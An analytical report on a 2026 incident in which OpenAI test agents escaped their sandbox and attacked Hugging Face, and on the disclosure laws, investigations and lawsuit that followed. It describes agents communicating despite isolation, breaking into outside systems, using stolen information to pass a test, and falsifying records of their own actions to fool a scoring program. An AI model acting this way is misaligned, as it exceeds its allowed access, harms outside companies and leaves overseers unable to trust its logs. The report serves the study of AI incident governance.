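KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face admitted in its 16 July notice that it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to harmoniousdiscourse's *The Courtesy Regime*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore seems to have told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

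This order of events depended on the victim. A company with a weaker security team might not have noticed the intruders, and one more worried about its reputation might have kept quiet. The public would then have had to rely on OpenAI's monitoring, which by the company's account missed the attack while it was happening. SB 53's 15-day deadline would not have helped, because it runs from the developer's discovery. In Tech Policy Press, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen said it wants Congress to find out what happened between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery.

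### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither explained how the office had applied the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published in July on the legal site Lawfare, had already gone through the four definitions, though its reasoning may differ from the state's.

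Three of the definitions require harm that did not happen. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the definitions for tampering with a model's weights and for loss of control. The definition for catastrophic risk probably requires a disaster. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 does not require a developer to report that alone.

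The fourth definition covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its three elements uncertain:

- **Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or just using every available means to finish the task.
- **Acting outside a test designed to provoke the deception.** This element is arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and it did not plan for an attack on a real company.
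- **Demonstrating a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial damage and is far removed from the disasters the law describes.

KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reads the exemption too broadly.

The evidence on deception became stronger after Snow spoke. On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the observed cases, the agents were trying to fool the program scoring the test, not human staff. OpenAI could argue that this was cheating rather than an attack on its monitoring. The state could reply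 that a developer's staff rely on the same records to see what its agents did. Even if the state won that argument, it would have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has to decide whether an incident qualifies before this kind of evidence exists. A 15-day deadline counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have expired on 5 August, three weeks before the investigators published. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires developers to already have the information that reports are supposed to produce. They would make loss of control and model theft reportable even when nobody is hurt.

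A report under SB 53 might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena want to know, among other things, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took, whether the company had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned the companies affected. The law's reporting form does not require answers to any of these questions. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, so their laws would probably not have required a report either.

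Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. An audit might have caught the warning signs in May, but only if it had happened at the right time and the auditors had looked at internal testing.

### Why European law probably did

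*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that it might not cover future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That category fits a break-in at another company better than any category in SB 53 does.

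The Act's duty to report serious incidents may not cover models that a company has not released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The reporting duty applies to companies that have put a model on the market. The attack involved two OpenAI models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI could have argued that no duty applied, even though unreleased models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

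The severity of the harm could also be disputed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

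The AI Office can request information without waiting for a report. Its enforcement powers began in August, and by the end of that month it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, Huxiu reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their summer incidents because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. If it does, Europe's main advantage over California may be that officials can demand more information when a company's report is inadequate.

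### What METR and Redwood could check

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions in their first report about how the company had assembled the data, and again after they noted in their second that the data were incomplete.

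The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators had assumed that a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the scoring program worked. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records alone, because that conclusion depended on reading the agents' reasoning.

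The investigation had several limits:

- **Dates.** OpenAI restricted it to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.
- **Subject.** The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.
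- **Data.** A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing, and error-prone AI agents did much of the analysis.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than 100.

The investigators guarded against misleading redactions by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement about what was important, but they at least know that the investigators saw the full version.

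Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. His objection to the report's scope is a strong one. The report provides good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of what managers knew in May or why testing continued.

The investigators' independence is also open to question. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted about $400,000 in free access to its models for their analysis. METR's work also depends on good relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions. Given that admission, the report is more likely to have softened or omitted something than to have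 stated a false finding.

The outside investigators argue that the exercise sets an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and provided more data when they asked. If they had waited for a legal power to demand access, they might have got nothing for months. But a developer with more to hide could set narrower terms or invite nobody. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. The two propose giving authorities investigative powers, which would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

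### The other developers

When OpenAI made its announcement, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might also have had failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By 9 September, Anthropic had described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Google confirmed the same month that its Gemini model had entered other companies' systems, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

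The rush of disclosures after OpenAI's fits the view of Avin and colleagues that developers share incidents more readily when their competitors do too. The second company to admit a break-in also attracts less attention than the first. The other companies may have searched their logs for the first time only then, or feared that a victim would name them.

Not every known incident was disclosed voluntarily. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. harmoniousdiscourse therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that everything known about such failures comes from voluntary disclosure. The claim is closer to the truth for developers' own reporting. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

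OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53 goes beyond reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would address the July failure better than a lower reporting threshold would, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed. Someone independent would still have to check whether the monitoring worked.

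Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of some powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a commentator named Laseter, who warns that if new rules discourage voluntary reports, governments and companies could end up less informed.

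### The California lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the suit does not depend on whether the incident met SB 53's threshold.

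The case is largely about whether OpenAI's safety claims were true. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored its experiments. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face counts against any such promise. Either nobody at OpenAI noticed hundreds of its agents attacking another company for about two and a half days, or the statement is false and OpenAI misled people about what it knew.

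The investigation also produced a figure that no reporting law had produced. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The definitions may differ, since a company could report minor escapes to investigators that it would not think worth publishing. The larger figure also comes from OpenAI, so it leaves out any incidents the company missed.

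A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by sending mostly public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

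Pusateri's complaint has some merit. Other developers' models also broke into outside systems, and the lawsuit's figure of about 700 agents matches the one in a report that OpenAI made possible by inviting investigators in. A developer deciding whether to invite investigators may conclude that openness is dangerous. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If cooperating after an incident excused either, promises made before it would mean little.

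The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. They could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every misled customer as a separate violation. The most valuable result for outsiders might be the internal records that OpenAI would have to produce if the case went ahead.

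### Whether an insider report played a part

There is no public sign that an insider report helped reveal the incident, but this does not rule one out. SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports to the Attorney General out of public records, and journalists protect their sources, so an insider could have helped Reuters with the German case.

Insiders have spoken publicly about the wider danger. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job was the risk of models hacking through the infrastructure around them. These statements support the view that the danger was foreseeable, but they don't establish what OpenAI's managers knew before July.

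Huxiu reports that OpenAI's team saw unusual communications between agents during testing in May but let training continue. An insider who was there could be most useful in explaining whether the team understood what it was seeing, who decided to continue, and whether anyone objected. The METR and Redwood investigation excluded that period, and the state says OpenAI has withheld details of other incidents.

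Suppose an OpenAI engineer had taken the May evidence to the Attorney General in June. Even if SB 53 covered the engineer, a few odd messages between agents would probably not have given them reasonable cause to expect a disaster. Evidence that the agents were already breaking into outside systems would have made the case stronger.

The engineer might have been safer reporting that OpenAI was breaking its own rules. The complaint alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies were also part of its published safety framework, California's general whistleblower law would have protected the engineer. Otherwise, the engineer would have had to point to another legal violation, such as unauthorised access to someone else's computers.
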